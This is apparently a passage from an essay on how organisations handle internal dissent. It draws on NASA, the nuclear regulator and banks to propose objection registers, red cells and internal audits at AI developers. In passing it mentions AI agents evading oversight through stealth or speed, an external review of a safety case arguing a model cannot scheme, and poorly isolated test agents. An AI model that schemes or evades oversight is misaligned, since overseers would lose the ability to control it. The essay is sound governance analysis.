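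NASA's procedure has two weaknesses that would matter more at an AI company. It requires dissenters to give a "clear and sound rationale", so the testers who said an update to GPT-4o "felt" slightly off would probably not have qualified. It also applies only once there is a decision to dissent from. In 2024, NASA spent weeks debating whether two astronauts could safely return on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft, which had suffered thruster failures. The Space Review reported rumours of formal dissents, but officials said there was no consensus yet to dissent from.

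NASA eventually brought Starliner back without its crew, as the cautious side had wanted. But The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that NASA's investigation, released in February 2026 and based on 66 interviews, found that over-optimistic presentations had "discouraged dissenting views". One person compared arguing the other side to "pushing a rock uphill". Some staff felt they had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

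An employee who thinks a threat model is missing a pathway usually has no decision to challenge, because nobody decided to leave the pathway out. A developer could solve this by approving, before testing begins, a dated list of the pathways it considered and rejected.

### The nuclear regulator: a panel, a decision and an appeal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes two formal procedures its staff can use to dissent. They can file a "non-concurrence" to object to a draft, or a Differing Professional Opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Staff don't file non-concurrences very often. The scale on the agency's chart of them from 2007 to 2019 stops at 25 a year.

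The second procedure is more elaborate. Under the NRC's directive (2023), an employee or contractor submits the opinion, and a panel of employees who know the subject reviews it. A senior official then considers the panel's report and gives the submitter a decision with reasons and any follow-up actions and deadlines. The submitter can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. The official who made the first decision must state their views on the disputed points.

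The NRC may also publish the file. In one case about the closure of a reactor safety issue, it released the panel's report from March 2009, the appeal decision from that November, and the submitter's request for publication. Outsiders can therefore follow the argument from start to finish, which isn't possible for any known dispute inside OpenAI's SAG.

The choice of panel can undermine the procedure. An NRC employee named Pruett objected when the agency allowed a reactor at the Palo Verde plant to run for up to 21 days, and later up to 62, with one emergency diesel generator unavailable. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, management chose three panel members and one came from Pruett's list. The panel reported that it was "not unanimous" in supporting the approvals. A developer could avoid this problem by letting each side choose one reviewer and those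 two choose a third.

The bigger problem is that staff may not trust the process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through a Differing Professional Opinion, and 53% thought their co-workers wouldn't use non-concurrence. The union is a longstanding critic of the NRC, and some of the other 85% may prefer to talk to a supervisor. Still, if three employees notice the same problem and each has an independent 15% chance of filing, there is about a 39% chance that anyone will.

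Staff who had used the procedure described it less favourably. Renee Pedersen, who had run both programmes for years, wrote an internal study of reprisals that the NRC circulated in January 2018, according to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). Utility Dive reports that everyone who answered the study's 2016 survey of people who had filed differing opinions felt excluded from work activities and passed over for promotion. These are respondents' own impressions, and there were probably few respondents because few employees file. The NRC cited the study when it revised the procedure in 2023, but these surveys predate the revision and so can't show whether it helped.

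Speed is another difficulty. The NRC aims to reach a decision within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, or about ten months. Anthropic released at least two newer models in the five months after Claude Opus 4. AI developers would therefore do better to copy non-concurrence, which lets staff object while a document is still a draft. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also recommends matching the effort spent on a dispute to its importance for safety. At an AI company, most objections might need only a written reply within a few days.

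### Banks: the power to change a model

A bank's "model" is a quantitative method, for example one that estimates how many borrowers will default. US regulators want banks to subject such models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), these reviewers need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get models changed. The 2011 guidance it replaced similarly listed competence, incentives and influence.

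It is hard to find an AI reviewer who clearly has all of these. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group isn't independent of the chief executive, and METR has only as much influence over Anthropic as the company allows.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to warn the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Banks should also consider whether several models depend on the same assumption. The equivalent shared assumption at Anthropic is that its AI models can't hide what they are doing.

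Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. So although it defines effective challenge well, it doesn't require any AI developer to meet that definition.

### Does it help to appoint a critic?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether people think differently when a dissenter is sincere. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or made identical arguments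 for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate tended to make them think of more support for their original view, while the sincere dissenter made them consider other possibilities. A later experiment measured the quantity and quality of solutions to a problem, and Varol (2018) reports that only sincere dissent improved them. Sincere dissent worked better even in groups where participants knew that the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

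Appointed critics can still be useful. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using another structured form of dissent, dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. This is encouraging because a threat model consists largely of assumptions. However, the experiment didn't test either method against a sincere dissenter.

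Nemeth's result is also limited to the effect of sincerity, because she gave sincere and role-playing dissenters the same arguments. A standing red cell can spend weeks finding better arguments, and if it discovers that a biological filter is switched off, that discovery matters whether or not its members were playing a role. Sincerity matters more for questions of judgement, such as whether to worry about trained biologists.

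A developer should fill its red cell with people who already doubt the company's assumptions, and let them agree when they are convinced. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team seems to work this way, since it accepted the conclusion of the 2025 sabotage report while disputing parts of the argument. OpenAI's planned dissent reports on training runs are closer to devil's advocacy, because they are compulsory. OpenAI could first ask whether any employee has real doubts, and assign someone to write the dissent only if nobody comes forward.

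### Proposals for AI developers

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has adapted the "three lines" model for AI companies. The people whose work creates the risk are the first line, the specialists who challenge them are the second, and internal auditors are the third. Hubinger used the three lines model to describe Anthropic's red cell, and the European code of practice divides responsibilities in a similar way.

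The specialists address the problem of managers judging their own risks, while auditors are better at catching rules that nobody follows and safeguards that don't work, such as Anthropic's missing biological filters. Schuett warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that audits slow a company down and are limited by the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* examines practical choices such as who should conduct audits and how often. Outside auditors may be more independent, but giving them secret technical information creates a security risk. Frequent audits keep up with new models but cause more friction. A reasonable compromise would be a small permanent audit team that brings in a specialist for each threat model.

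Other proposals concern safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the people building the argument first hold regular sessions to attack it themselves, and that the company then appoint "internal challengers", experts who had no part in building the case, to look for further weaknesses. The challengers' review addresses blind spots that the builders share, and it can happen before anyone has test results to defend. The paper also cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

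The challengers' objections also need to be kept on record. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example of a register that lists unresolved objections, or "defeaters", next to the claims they could undermine. The first two rows below paraphrase entries from that register, and the third is an invented entry for the microbiologist.

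| Claim | Objection | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as stealthy as the best humans | They may act faster than anyone can respond, however stealthy they are | Acknowledged, unresolved | High |
| Two claims about what the AI is unable to do | Both depend on the same indirect method of testing | Open, acknowledged | High |
| Only novices need help to make a known biological agent | Trained biologists may gain more than novices do | Open, with the manager's reply attached | High |

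A register like this would have shown Anthropic's approvers, and later its board, which criticisms of the February 2026 Risk Report remained unanswered. A safety case can still succeed with entries open, and a company with no open entries probably isn't looking very hard for objections. The register would be of little use if the team that wrote a threat model could mark an objection as resolved on its own. Either the objector or someone independent of both sides should have to agree that it is resolved.

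These proposals could fit into a short procedure. Before testing starts, any employee with access to the draft threat model could file an objection, and the people who wrote the draft would have to reply in writing within five working days. If the objector wasn't satisfied, an executive who doesn't run the product would decide within another five. The board would receive every serious objection that the executive rejected, along with the reply. The procedure would add at most two weeks, during which the company could prepare the tests that nobody disputes.

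### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA, the NRC and banks can usually settle more of a dispute with evidence than AI companies can. Starliner's thrusters had already failed on two uncrewed flights. Pruett could compare the Palo Verde approvals with the NRC's own regulations. A bank can compare a model's forecasts with what borrowers actually did. Two experts at an AI company who disagree about whether a biologist could use a model to cause a pandemic have no record of such attacks to consult.

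The NRC also differs from an AI developer because it is a regulator. Its dissenters are government employees, and the agency earns nothing by launching a product early. If NRC staff still fear that dissent will hurt their careers, AI company employees whose shares depend on the next model may be even more reluctant to speak up. Banks' commercial incentives are closer to those of AI developers, but supervisors have examined banks' models for many years.

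*Stifling Dissent*, a report on US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes procedures that only make sure leaders know about a dissenting view from those that investigate the dispute and reach a conclusion. The second kind exists mostly where disagreements are technical. POGO found few public examples of either kind changing a policy.

AI developers need some of each. They can run a trial to investigate whether a model helps trained biologists, but no trial can establish how many biologists would want to start a pandemic. A panel could only replace one person's guess about that number with another's. It would be better to give the people who decide both estimates, along with what each side would accept as evidence that it was wrong.

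Weak evidence is a good reason to write disagreements down. When a bridge collapses, engineers can examine the wreckage to find out whose calculation was wrong. An AI company may wait years for comparable evidence, and by then people will have left or will remember their predictions as better than they were. Suppose a developer records 50 rejected objections in a year, and later tests, near misses or other incidents show that five were right. If four of those five were about who the attacker might be, the company has learned where its threat models are weakest without waiting for a catastrophe.

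### The risk of writing it down

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other. If an OpenAI employee had written a memo in June 2026 warning that the test agents weren't properly isolated, that memo would be powerful evidence for California in its lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that staff should raise such worries only in conversation.

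Nobody seems to have measured how often this fear changes what AI safety staff write, but publishing outside criticism raises a similar concern. An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals, found "important gaps and shortcomings". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) acknowledges that publishing such criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. Employees could similarly withhold objections if they expected a newspaper to quote them.

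A developer can reduce this drawback by recording dissent without committing to publish it. The NRC keeps every completed file but decides case by case whether to release it. An AI company could send full objections to its executives and directors and publish only the number of objections. The documents could still end up in court, but staff would know who would normally read them.

Avoiding written records doesn't protect a company very well. Mira Murati could still testify to what Altman had told her about reviewing GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI could not point to a published record of the decision in response. A company that rejected a warning for good reasons is better off if it wrote those reasons down at the time.
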